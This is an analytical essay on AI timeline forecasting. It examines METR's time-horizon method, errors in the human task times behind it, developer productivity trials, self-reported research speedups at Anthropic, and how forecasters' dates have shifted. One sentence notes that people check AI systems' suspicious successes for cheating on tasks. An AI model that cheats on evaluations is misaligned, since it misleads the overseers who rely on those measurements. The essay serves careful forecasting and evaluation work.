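AI 2027 models the time needed to close unlisted gaps as a lognormal quantity, which can't be negative, so including it can only make the forecast later. A project manager's 20% margin also only moves the date later. Both methods treat anything the forecaster overlooked as a source of delay.

The software record supports that assumption more for whole projects than for their parts. On the three industrial projects, slightly more activities took less than their minimum than took more than their maximum. But in the study of the 2,400-hour project, every estimate that missed was too low. Jørgensen and colleagues suggest that forgotten activities explain the difference, because they add to the total without making any listed activity take longer.

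A list of gaps can also include a step that turns out to be unnecessary, because training that closes one gap may close the next one too. Lifland and Jurkovic allowed for some of this by making the later gaps small, but a gap in their model never disappears.

Model errors can also make a forecast too late. In their reply to titotal, the forecasters discuss Davidson's Full Takeoff Model, which inspired much of their own. They think some of the main inputs to Davidson's model were badly wrong, and that correcting them would move its median date for transformative AI from about 2040 to about 2030. That change is larger than any of the corrections to AI 2027, and in the opposite direction. AI also sped up research in 2026 by more than Lifland's group had thought likely.

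An interval built from past errors automatically allows for good surprises, because the record includes projects that finished under their estimates. Suppose a forecast puts a milestone 40 months away. Adding a 20% margin moves the forecast to 48 months and leaves no room for an early arrival. If the forecaster's past errors looked like those of the ten invented projects, the central figure would be 46 months and the 80% interval would run from 32 to 104 months. People who need safeguards in place before the milestone should plan for it to arrive in 32 months.

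## Checking the human task times behind AI capability trends

Forecasters who extrapolate the growth of AI time horizons don't need to list the steps to automated research, but they still rely on estimates of software work. METR measures an AI system's ability by how long the tasks it can complete take people. Where METR has no reliable human time for a task, it uses an expert's estimate, and experts can misjudge how long a task will take, just as project managers do with projects.

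### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR starts with a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) analyses the 228 tasks in the version METR introduced in January 2026. The longest take people about 30 hours. Each task has written instructions and a program that marks the result as a success or a failure.

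METR pays professionals to attempt the tasks and times them, typically with about four attempts per task. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times. If one person finishes in one hour and another in four, the geometric mean is √(1 × 4), or two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half.

Next, METR runs an AI system on the same tasks. It makes six runs per task, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, and people check suspicious successes for cheating. METR fits a curve to the results, in which the probability of success, p, falls as the human time, t, rises:

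ln(p / (1 − p)) = β × log₂(h / t).

Here h is the 50% time horizon, and β measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the right-hand side is zero and p is 50%. If h is four hours and β is 0.6, the system has a 77% chance of succeeding at a one-hour task and a 23% chance at a 16-hour task. Its 80% time horizon is about 48 minutes.

The last step is to plot the leading systems' horizons on a logarithmic scale against their release dates and fit a straight line. If the line rises from one hour to eight hours in a year, the horizon has doubled three times, so the doubling time is four months.

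A time horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long the AI system works. When agents succeed, they are usually several times faster than people. A system's success rate also varies among tasks at its horizon, rather than being 50% on each. METR reports that GPT-5, which had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, and failed every time on another third. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across the whole dataset. Repeated runs on a task all ended the same way in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the curve had described each task correctly. Tasks that take people equally long can therefore differ a great deal in how hard they are for AI.

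### Which human times are estimates

METR could not get a valid human time for 29% of the tasks (about 66), for example because too few people succeeded, so it used an expert's value instead. Some of these values are times from quality checks of the task, and others are estimates. An expert who reads the instructions and writes down "20 hours" is making the same kind of estimate as a developer who predicts how long a new feature will take.

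Cotra (2026) points out in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that human completion times for long tasks are guessed more often than those for short tasks. An obvious reason is the cost of measuring them. Four attempts at a 30-hour task take 120 hours of professional time, or three working weeks, and some of the attempts will fail.

In a January 2026 note for METR, Thomas Kwa, one of the method's main authors, argues that errors in the human times have little effect on the long-run trend, because the longest tasks take about 10,000 times as long as the shortest, a range of about 13 doublings. If the longest tasks really took twice as long as METR thought, there would be about 14 doublings over the same period, and the doubling time would be only 7% shorter.

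However, forecasters often extend the recent trend, which depends on the long tasks. Kwa credits a colleague, Tom Cunningham, with observing that most of the long tasks have no timed human attempts, so METR could be misjudging how much progress accelerated in 2025. Suppose the best systems' measured time horizon rose from one hour to eight hours in a year, but the tasks rated at eight hours really take people 16. The horizon then doubled four times instead of three, and the doubling time was three months instead of four.

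The recent trend has also depended on very few tasks. In *How to game the METR plot*, LessWrong user shash42 (2025) counted only 14 tasks of one to four hours in the original set, although the best systems' horizons were in that range in 2025. METR has since added more.

### Which way the errors point

The software record suggests that the experts' time estimates are too short. If tasks take 30% longer than the experts think, a system with a measured horizon of ten hours has a true horizon of 13 hours. METR's chart then understates what AI can do, and a forecast based on it gives dates that are slightly too late. If experts underestimate long tasks by a larger percentage than short ones, the chart also understates how fast the horizon is growing.

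But the record is a weak guide here, because most of the developers in it were estimating their own team's work, while METR's experts estimate how long somebody else would take. In the experiments on the planning fallacy, people who estimated how long others would take gave times that were too long. Jørgensen's seven consultancy teams also overestimated two projects that were smaller than their usual work. METR could settle the matter by asking experts to estimate tasks that people have already been timed on, without showing the experts those times.

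An error in the experts' times may also cancel out. Suppose a forecaster sets the horizon required for automated coding at 250 hours because a typical lab project is supposed to take that long. If such projects really take 325 hours, the required horizon should be 30% higher. If METR's times for long tasks should also be 30% higher, the forecast date is still right.

METR leaves failed attempts out of its human task times, because people often failed for reasons that had little to do with the task. This makes the times shorter. Suppose two people finish in four and nine hours, and two others give up after ten. METR records six hours, the geometric mean of the two successful times, although three of the four people worked longer. METR once used its testers' success rates to calculate a time horizon for them, in the same way as for AI, and got about one hour. That was roughly the horizon of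 Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best system in METR's first results in March 2025.

METR's choice of testers makes its task times longer. The testers are skilled, with about five years of relevant experience on average, but they usually know nothing about the task beyond its instructions. METR therefore thinks its times are probably too long for experts doing similar work in their own jobs. It suggests reading a two-hour task as one that would take a new hire or a freelancer two hours.

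On METR's own code repositories, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the regular maintainers. At those ratios, an AI system with a 16-hour horizon could replace only one to three hours of a maintainer's work. The gap is probably smaller for METR's test tasks, which are self-contained and require less background knowledge. But researchers at an AI lab mostly work on code they know well, so the gap matters for a forecast of when AI could replace them. The gap could account for much of the twentyfold difference that Lifland allowed between METR's tasks and real work.

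Unfamiliarity could also distort the growth rate. Suppose a contractor needs three hours to learn a codebase, whatever the size of the job. A repair that takes a maintainer 20 minutes takes the contractor 3 hours 20 minutes, and one that takes the maintainer 20 hours takes the contractor 23. The second job is 60 times as long as the first for the maintainer but only about seven times as long for the contractor. Horizons measured in contractor time would therefore grow more slowly than horizons measured in maintainer time. This distortion would be smaller or absent if big jobs require much more background knowledge than small ones.

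### How far the errors move a forecast

In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (November 2026), the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler tested how several of these errors affect METR's results. METR's calculation treats each human task time as exact. The reanalysis accounted for the uncertainty from failed attempts, tasks with few attempts and tasks that nobody completed, and carried it through to the horizons and the doubling time.

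The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons were less stable. Their confidence intervals became 14% wider, and counting failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%. A systematic error as large as the usual spread between people raised or lowered them by a factor of 2.3.

Such an error leaves the doubling time alone because the doubling time depends only on ratios. If every human time is 2.3 times too short, every horizon is too, and the ratio between any two horizons stays the same. The error changes only the date on which the trend reaches a given level:

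shift in date = doubling time × log₂(error factor).

A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings. Recent estimates of the doubling time are mostly between three and four months. At 3.6 months per doubling, 1.2 doublings take a little over four months. The table applies the formula to the errors described so far and, for comparison, also shows results for the slower doubling time of 2019 to 2025. The first row assumes that all the relevant times are experts' estimates.

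| Error | Factor | Shift at 3.6 months per doubling | Shift at 7 months per doubling | Corrected date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts' times are too short, and tasks take 30% longer | 1.3 | 1.4 months | 2.6 months | Earlier |
| Failed attempts left out | 1.28–1.47 | 1.3–2 months | 2.5–4 months | Earlier |
| Systematic error in all human times | 2.3 | 4.3 months | 8.4 months | Either |
| Outsiders timed instead of regular staff | 5–18 | 8–15 months | 16–29 months | Later |

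The usual software overrun is therefore one of the smallest corrections to a trend forecast. When horizons double every few months, even a large error in the human task times shifts the forecast date only slightly. An error in the doubling time matters more the further the trend has to go. If the doubling time is 3.6 months, a 10% error in it shifts a forecast that needs ten doublings by 3.6 months, and one that needs 16 by nearly six months.

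ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave the hardest tasks to its strongest people, a bias that might change the doubling time. If METR did, the times for those tasks are too short compared with the rest, and AI has progressed faster than the chart shows. The post asks METR for the data needed to check.

The choice of tasks has already changed the doubling time by more than any version of the reanalysis did. When METR (2026) re-estimated 14 systems on its larger task set in January, the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89, or 18%. In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting a mistake in its curve fitting lowered the horizons of recent systems by up to 20% and had less effect on older ones. At 3.6 months per doubling, a 20% reduction equals about five weeks of growth.

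### Whether longer tasks are harder for AI

A task's human time can be accurate and still be a poor guide to how difficult the task is for AI. METR fits its curve by assuming that each doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian dropped this assumption and used the results of 26 AI systems to estimate how difficulty changes with task length.

Difficulty rose fairly steadily with task length, except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly rose. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

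A more flexible curve will always fit past data at least as well, so Nguyen and Fithian also tested theirs by dividing the tasks into five groups and predicting the results in each group from the other four. Both versions of their method were more accurate than a METR-style curve on all 12 measures. Much of the improvement came from six systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. The curves were almost identical for the strongest systems, so the flat stretch matters more for the history of the trend than for recent horizons.

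The two statisticians also estimated each system's ability without converting it into human time. After rescaling, these scores matched METR's published horizons almost exactly, so METR's chart may track AI ability well even where the hours on its axis are misleading. The paper does not dispute that growth has been exponential.

It also assumes that METR measured the human times properly, which ErnestScribbler tested. Neither analysis provides much evidence about tasks longer than those in the data. Jurkovic's requirement of 250 hours for a superhuman coder is about eight times the length of the longest task, and Lifland's requirement of ten working years is more than 600 times its length. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why difficulty must keep rising at the same rate up to those lengths. Horizons will grow rapidly if a year-long project is hardly more difficult for AI than a month-long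 one, but each doubling will require more progress than the last if, as Newman argues, large projects need skills that small ones don't.

We can't tell from past horizons which is more likely. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (Moss, 2026) found that four reasonable trend shapes fit METR's data equally well but gave very different forecasts. In Kwa's example from the AI Futures Project's model, changing only how much harder or easier each doubling becomes can move the arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2050, a far larger shift than any correction to the human times would cause.

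Kwa adds that nobody has defined what a horizon of several years would mean. All of METR's tasks at the time were self-contained, and none involved working with another person. A "three-year horizon" might describe an AI that can do a three-year project with a manager's normal feedback, or one that can do it with no feedback. Forecasters who require such a horizon should say which they mean, because the second is harder.

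Human time is also less useful for predicting AI success in some other kinds of work. METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for computer tasks that depend on vision than for software tasks. In OpenAI's tests on paid freelance programming jobs, the price of a job did not predict whether AI would succeed, even though price should roughly reflect the hours a job takes. A forecast for all of AI research can't assume that one horizon applies to every part of it.

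### Time horizons in 2026

METR's estimates became much less precise as AI systems improved:

| AI system | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 hours 49 minutes | 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

Kwa wrote of the first figure that the true horizon could as easily be 3.5 hours as 6.5. The second interval covers 3.6 doublings, or about 13 months of progress at 3.6 months per doubling. The intervals became so wide because the best systems could do most of the tasks, and METR needs plenty of tasks that a system can't do to locate the point where it succeeds half the time. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to the chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with that task set.

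METR's update of November 20, 2026 uses a new task set with more open-ended tasks and some much longer ones. Newsroom America reports that some capabilities were still improving exponentially, although the systems remained weaker on tasks that require judgment. Longer tasks make it possible to measure stronger systems, but they increase the reliance on estimates of human times, since few people can be timed on a job that lasts weeks. Kinniment and colleagues warn in the update's title that the relevant capabilities are "getting harder to measure".

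The choice of doubling time now matters more than most errors in the human times. Going from 16 hours to Jurkovic's 250 hours takes about four doublings. That would take about a year at the 89-day doubling time METR measured for the period since 2024, 16 months at the four-month doubling time Newsroom America gives for the earlier chart, and 28 months at the long-run doubling time of seven months. Anyone who uses the fastest rate should have a reason to think it will last, because METR has measured it over only about two years.

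Records from inside the labs suggest that horizons on real work are far shorter than those extrapolated from METR's chart. Naam found that, at 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The comparison is indirect because it uses an index of many benchmarks to estimate what METR would have measured. Some of the gap may come from that conversion, and some from the difference between contractors and regular staff. Even so, a factor of 33 is about five doublings, or a year and a half if each doubling takes 3.6 months.

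Naam also argues that the gap is widening, since OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew more slowly between June and October than the extrapolation did. OpenAI's success rates for unaided agents, given earlier, point to faster growth over a longer period. On a curve like METR's, their rise between March and October corresponds to roughly two doublings of the horizon, or one every three and a half months. That is close to METR's recent rate, although the change in the mix of delegated tasks may account for part of the rise.

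On the same curve, the October success rates give a 50% horizon of a little over two hours for OpenAI's own work. A forecaster who started from that figure instead of METR's would also have to state the required horizon in hours of work by OpenAI's staff. Lifland set his ten-year requirement for METR's tasks, so combining it with a two-hour start would count the gap between tests and real work twice.

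## Checking reports of how much AI speeds up research

Many forecasts assume that AI will speed up its own development, and this assumption can move a date much further than the usual software overrun. A milestone that is 24 months away at the earlier pace is 17 months away at 1.4 times that pace and less than 13 at 1.9 times. Forecasters choose this multiplier partly from how much researchers say AI speeds up their own work. These reports are effort estimates too, because they depend on how long the researchers think the work would have taken without AI, and nobody did it that way.

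### Estimating the time without AI

A speedup is the time a job would take without AI divided by the time it takes with AI. A researcher who finishes a job in 10 hours and says AI made it four times faster is estimating that the job would otherwise have taken 40 hours. A project estimate can be compared with the actual time once the project ends, but the 40-hour estimate usually goes unchecked because hardly anyone repeats a finished job without AI.

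Better records of the work can show how long it took with AI, but not how long it would have taken without AI. In February, a researcher at METR (2026) estimated time savings from transcripts of colleagues' sessions with coding agents. The researcher measured the time with AI by adding up the 10-minute windows in which a person had typed at least one message, but the time without AI was still an estimate.

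The software record suggests that people would underestimate how long a job would take without AI, and so understate the speedup. Suppose someone reports that AI cut a 40-hour job to 10 hours, a speedup of 4. If the job would have taken 52 hours without AI, a 30% overrun, the true speedup is 5.2. In METR's first developer trial, however, developers overestimated the speedup.

### The 2025 trial

From February to June 2025, METR ran a trial with 16 experienced developers from major open-source projects. The developers picked 246 tasks from their to-do lists, splitting large jobs into pieces of an hour or two, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. METR then randomly chose which tasks they could use AI on. This should have made the two sets of tasks about equally hard, so any large difference in time should come from the AI tools.

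The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, but the tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (confidence interval 2% to 39%). After the trial, they still believed that AI had cut their time by about 20%.

A developer who knows that a task took 119 minutes with AI, and thinks AI saved 20% of the time, must believe it would have taken 149 minutes without AI. If it would really have taken 100 minutes, that estimate is about 50% too high. Raising it further to allow for the usual software overrun would make the error worse.

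The slowdown is weak evidence about current tools or other developers, because the trial tested the tools of early 2025 on people who knew their code very well. The gap between the developers' estimates and the measurements is harder to dismiss, because they had just done the work, on projects they had known for years, and were still wrong about whether AI had saved them time.

### Why METR had to change the design

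METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, who submitted more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) published the results in February:

| Group | Change in time when AI was allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

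Both later results are consistent with AI making no difference. But METR thinks they probably understate the speedup, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30 to 50% of those surveyed had kept some tasks out of the trial so they wouldn't have to do them without AI. One said they avoided tasks that would take them 20 hours but that AI could finish in two. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put off more people.

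A few missing tasks can hide most of the effect. Suppose a developer has eight tasks that each take 2 hours without AI and 1.8 hours with it, and two tasks that each take 20 hours without AI and 2 hours with it. The ten tasks together take 56 hours without AI and 18.4 hours with it, a speedup of 3.0. If the developer submits only the first eight to the trial, the measured speedup is 1.1.

The time records had also become less reliable. Some developers worked on something else while an agent ran, then struggled to say how many hours each task had taken. Others never finished the tasks they had to do without AI.

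An outside reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, tried to account for the missing tasks and developers. It deliberately used values that favoured a high speedup and arrived at about 20%. However, it derived the missing effects from the observed ones, so it could not have detected the tenfold savings that some developers described.

METR concluded in its *Progress Report* (2026) that recent models speed developers up, but that its randomized method could no longer measure by how much. It is considering shorter experiments with better pay, fixed tasks that developers can't choose, and trials in which each person either uses AI for everything or not at all. The last option would make it even harder to recruit people who dislike working without AI.

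### What Anthropic's staff reported

With no reliable trial, forecasters have relied on surveys from inside the labs, and Anthropic has published the most. In one of the company's system cards (the reports that accompany new models), heavy users of its AI reported a median uplift of 2x and a mean of more than 3x, according to the LessWrong user wunan. When Anthropic polled 130 research staff in March 2026, the median answer was about four times as much output, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that by October staff were saying the most capable internal model made them about 12 times faster.

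The three figures are not directly comparable. The first two are medians, while the last is an average from informal Slack polls answered with emoji, so a few very high answers could have raised it. The first survey covered only heavy users, and the polls did not all use the same question. Reported uplift almost certainly rose during the year, but perhaps by less than sixfold.

In May, before the October polls, METR (2026) criticised a staff survey that Anthropic had cited in a risk report as evidence that Claude Opus 4.6 could not automate research. METR objected to the small sample, the coarse answer options and how Anthropic had framed the questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed with the report that the risk was very low, but based this on other evidence, such as its own tests of the model.

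By then METR had also tried more careful questions in its own survey of 349 software engineers, researchers, academics, founders and managers, conducted between February and April (METR 2026). It asked separately about speed and value, comparing how long tasks take, and how useful a person's whole output is, with and without AI.

The speedup from AI can differ greatly from the increase in the value of the work. Suppose a researcher normally spends a 40-hour week on one analysis. With AI the analysis takes 20 hours, and while waiting for new data the researcher spends the other 20 on an interactive dashboard that would have taken 100 hours by hand. The week's work would have taken 140 hours without AI, so the speedup is 3.5. If the dashboard is worth only as much as 10 hours of the usual analysis, the value of the week's work has risen by a factor of 1.25.

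METR's respondents reported a median speedup of 3x, but a gain in value of only 1.4x to 2x, depending on the question's wording. METR suspects that Anthropic's staff report speed rather than value and count tasks they would never have done without AI. Forecasts need the value figure because completing unneeded tasks, such as building a dashboard nobody needed, does not improve the next model.

Even the value figures may be too high. METR examined seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more value questions. It could inspect public work by two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the gain. METR's own employees, who knew about the 2025 trial, gave lower answers than any other group. The sample was also far from random, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied.

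### Amdahl's law and the work AI does not speed up

Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, gives the overall gain when only part of a job becomes faster. If a share p of the work becomes s times faster, the whole job becomes

1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

times faster. Suppose 90 hours of a 100-hour project become ten times faster. Those hours shrink to 9, the other 10 stay as they were, and the project takes 19 hours. The whole is about 5.3 times faster. However fast the 90 hours become, the gain can never exceed ten.

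The law also provides a test of a claimed speedup. If someone does the same work 12 times faster, the tasks still done at the old speed can have taken at most a twelfth of the original time. In a 40-hour week, that is 3 hours 20 minutes for all meetings, disputed results and decisions about what to try next.

Dubach (2026) puts writing code at 25 to 35% of the work of producing software. At those shares, doubling coding speed makes software production 14 to 21% faster. AI researchers probably spend more of their time on code. Kwa (2026) assumes half, which is roughly the median of what people tell him is reasonable, though some colleagues at METR reject his note's conclusions. If coding takes half of a researcher's time, then by Amdahl's law even instant coding would only double the researcher's productivity.

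But the law assumes that people keep doing the same mix of work, and Anthropic's researchers have changed theirs. In the second quarter of 2026, contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. With a fixed mix and half their time spent on code, they could at most have doubled their code output. According to Brinsa, one researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to implement, and now try far more ideas.

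Kwa therefore uses a Cobb-Douglas function, a standard formula in economics in which people can shift effort towards whatever now takes less time. When half of the earlier time was spent on code, research output is the square root of code output times the square root of everything else. Producing eight times as much code with no change in the rest gives an uplift of √8, or about 2.8.

The result hardly changes if code is a somewhat better or worse substitute for other work. It falls to between 2.3 and 2.7 if AI speeds up routine code more than critical code, and to about 2 if AI-written programs are simply longer. In METR's first trial, developers added perhaps 1.8 times as many lines when they could use AI, though that figure is very uncertain. Kwa settles on about 2.5 for coding agents alone, and any help with reading, planning or writing would add to that.

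The March poll of Anthropic's staff gave 4x for roughly the same period. In the 2025 trial, developers thought AI made them 1.25 times as fast when it actually made them 0.84 times as fast, so they overstated its effect by a factor of about 1.5. Dividing 4 by 1.5 gives 2.7, close to Kwa's figure. The match could be luck, because the overstatement was measured on early tools and nobody knows whether it still applies.

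### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic used the company's internal data on how fast its models had been improving, so it gave forecasters evidence that did not depend on anyone's opinion of their own speed.

*METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the estimate from August 12 to October 29. They held about 15 interviews and reviewed benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. They had scores for unreleased models but did not ask to try those models, and Anthropic could refuse individual requests. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR relies on donations and takes no payment from AI companies, although they give it free use of their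 models.

The public part of the analysis uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how quickly scores rose before and after October 2025. For example, if scores rose by 10 points a year before then and 19 points a year after, the later pace would be 1.9 times the earlier one.

| Analysis | Pace relative to the earlier period |
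|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Alternative methods | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

The 95% interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Varying the choice of models and the assumptions about how hard the benchmarks are gives a wider range of 1.1 to 2.9. Most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well, so the wider range better reflects what a forecaster can infer from the scores.

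METR gives two possible explanations for the drop to 1.4 when the calculation includes other developers' models. The scores of Anthropic's earlier models may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later growth, or other companies may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does. Anthropic's progress was also fairly slow before late 2025, which makes its later growth look faster by comparison.

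Data from unreleased models strengthen the case for a lasting change. Mowshowitz points out that someone who looked only at public models could see a single jump, at Claude Mythos, with the old rate of progress before and after it. The unreleased models make that reading difficult, and adding the latest of them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. He also says that METR's team had not expected to find substantial acceleration, which makes it less likely that their expectations biased the result.

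METR guesses that about 80% of the current acceleration is due to AI. If the pace is 1.9 times the earlier rate, 80% of the extra 0.9 is 0.72, so AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It thinks other factors mattered a good deal in late 2025, and one researcher said hiring was probably the biggest. Anthropic's staff disagreed with one another about AI's share.

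New training methods are another possible explanation for faster AI progress. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of AI progress and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. A better training method raises benchmark scores whether people or AI systems invented it.

Outsiders can't check the 80% figure. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress, intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. The company said the details could help other developers go faster, which is plausible but also suits its own interests. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between safety and capabilities before METR had reached a conclusion. One member of METR's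 team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

Anthropic's statements had moved in the same direction. In April it wrote that AI had brought its progress "well short of" a sustained doubling, and in August that AI was speeding up research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the private version of the August document put the central estimate just below two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A lab's public statements can therefore lag behind its own figures, and a forecaster who assumed that labs always exaggerate would have been wrong here.

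### Converting the pace of progress into labour uplift

Doubling the pace of progress requires a much larger labour uplift, because researchers' work is only one of the things that improve models. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a deliberately simple model to convert between the two. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

Models improve because companies train them with more computing power and because researchers find better algorithms. If computing power keeps growing at the same rate, any speedup must come from algorithms. Suppose each used to contribute half of the progress. To double the total, algorithms must contribute three times as much as before, because compute still contributes a half and algorithms must supply the other one and a half. If algorithms used to contribute two thirds, they must contribute 2.5 times as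 much. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 times, partly because AI may not have caused the whole speedup.

Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If labour and experiment compute matter equally, and compute does not change, algorithmic progress grows with the square root of labour:

algorithmic pace = √(labour uplift).

Doubling algorithmic progress then takes 4 times the labour, and tripling it takes 9 times. Cotra uses "labour" to mean how fast researchers work, rather than how many there are. A tenfold uplift would be as if each researcher did ten days' work every day, with thinking, reading and talking all sped up too.

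Cotra then raises the estimate to about 10x for the present, because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner and the uplift has to keep growing to hold the new pace. Cotra notes that the estimate fits surprisingly well with the 12x from Anthropic's polls, but stresses that the true figure could be much higher or lower.

The square root is an assumption, and the answer is sensitive to it. Kwa cites an estimate by Ryan Greenblatt in which labour has an exponent of 0.55 instead of 0.5. Lifland and Jurkovic give a rough illustration in which making researchers 50% more productive speeds up algorithmic progress by 15%. This implies an exponent of about 0.34 if the relationship holds at larger scales, which they did not claim.

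| Algorithmic pace | Labour needed, exponent 0.55 | Exponent 0.5 (Cotra) | Exponent 0.34 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 3.5 | 4 | 7.5 |
| 2.5 times | 5.3 | 6.3 | 14 |
| 3 times | 7.4 | 9 | 24 |

### Whether the measured pace supports the self-reports

The measurement shows that when staff say in polls that they feel 12 times faster, their company's models are not improving 12 times faster. A forecaster who uses 12 as the pace of progress will get a date that is far too early.

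The self-reports do better as statements about labour. The table below reverses the conversion to show the pace that a reported uplift should produce. It uses Cotra's square root, assumes that algorithms contributed half of earlier progress, and ignores the loss of easy ideas.

| Source of the estimate | Labour uplift | Algorithmic pace | Overall pace from AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early survey of heavy users | 2 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
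| Kwa, second quarter of 2026 | 2.5 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| Staff poll, March 2026 | 4 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Slack polls, October 2026 | 12 | 3.5 | 2.2 |

With 80% of the acceleration credited to AI, METR's main estimate gives a pace of 1.7 from AI alone, which corresponds to a labour uplift of about 6. The version that includes all developers' models gives a pace of 1.3 and an uplift of 2.7. The March poll falls between these two estimates, and the October polls are well above both.

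Comparing the October polls with METR's measurement is a little unfair. METR measured progress over a whole year, during which reported uplift rose from perhaps 2x to 12x, and an idea found in October won't appear in a finished model until later. A figure from the middle of the year is a better match, so the measured pace roughly supports the self-reports from spring 2026 but doesn't test those from autumn.

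This check can't strongly support the reports either. If the true pace is anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9, the same arithmetic gives a labour uplift of 1.3 to 16, so almost any answer an employee might give would fit. Cotra's match between 10x and 12x is also weak evidence, because either number could easily be off by a factor of two.

Other evidence suggests a speedup below 12x. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model, though researchers saw "signs of life". People were still doing that work, and by Amdahl's law, even a small share of work done at the old speed would keep the overall speedup below 12x. An average speedup of 3x to 6x over the year fits the benchmark scores, Kwa's calculation from code, and the March poll, whether or not the poll is discounted for overconfidence.

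The October figure can be tested once the scores of 2027 arrive. If Anthropic's staff were 12 times as productive, and stay so, AI alone should push the pace of progress to about 2.2 times that of 2024 and 2025, or somewhat less once the easy ideas run out. Until then, forecasters who need a pace for Anthropic have better grounds for using 1.4 to 1.9 than any figure derived from the polls. That range applies only to a trend from before October 2025, because a trend fitted to the past year's models already includes the speedup.

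## Checking whether past AI forecasts ran late or early

METR found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, which surprised several careful forecasters, who had expected slower progress. Software projects tend to finish later than planned. If AI forecasts erred the same way, AI would instead keep reaching its milestones after the forecast dates.

Very few forecasts of human-level AI are old enough to check. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted that supercomputers would reach it by 2010, according to the AI Futures Project, and in 1999 he moved the date to 2040. Like the estimate for a late software project, his 1988 forecast allowed too little time.

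Forecasts of automated research are much newer, and nearly all are unresolved, so most of the evidence comes from forecasters revising their dates and from shorter-term forecasts about benchmarks, revenue and time horizons. A revised date shows only what the forecaster now believes. The shorter-term forecasts can be checked against outcomes, but they concern things that are easier to predict.

### How two forecasters' dates moved

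Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the AI 2027 scenario, have published an unusually long series of forecasts. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) lists their median dates for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The last row below applies the shift of about a year and a half that the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported in April.

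| Forecast made | Kokotajlo's median for AGI | Lifland's median for AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 | – |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| End of 2022 | 2027 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2029 | Mid-2033 |

Both men began with dates decades away and moved them much earlier. Then, in the nine months after AI 2027 appeared, Kokotajlo's median moved about two and a half years later, more than three times the time that had passed. That pattern is familiar from late software projects. By April 2026, however, both medians were moving earlier again.

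A forecaster who expects the next revision to push the date later should make that revision now, so a long run of revisions in one direction is a sign of bias. Lifland's median moved earlier five times in a row between 2021 and April 2025, which suggests that he was adjusting too slowly to fast progress. The reversals since then show no steady bias either way. But the two men work together and share models, so their revisions provide little more evidence than one forecaster's would.

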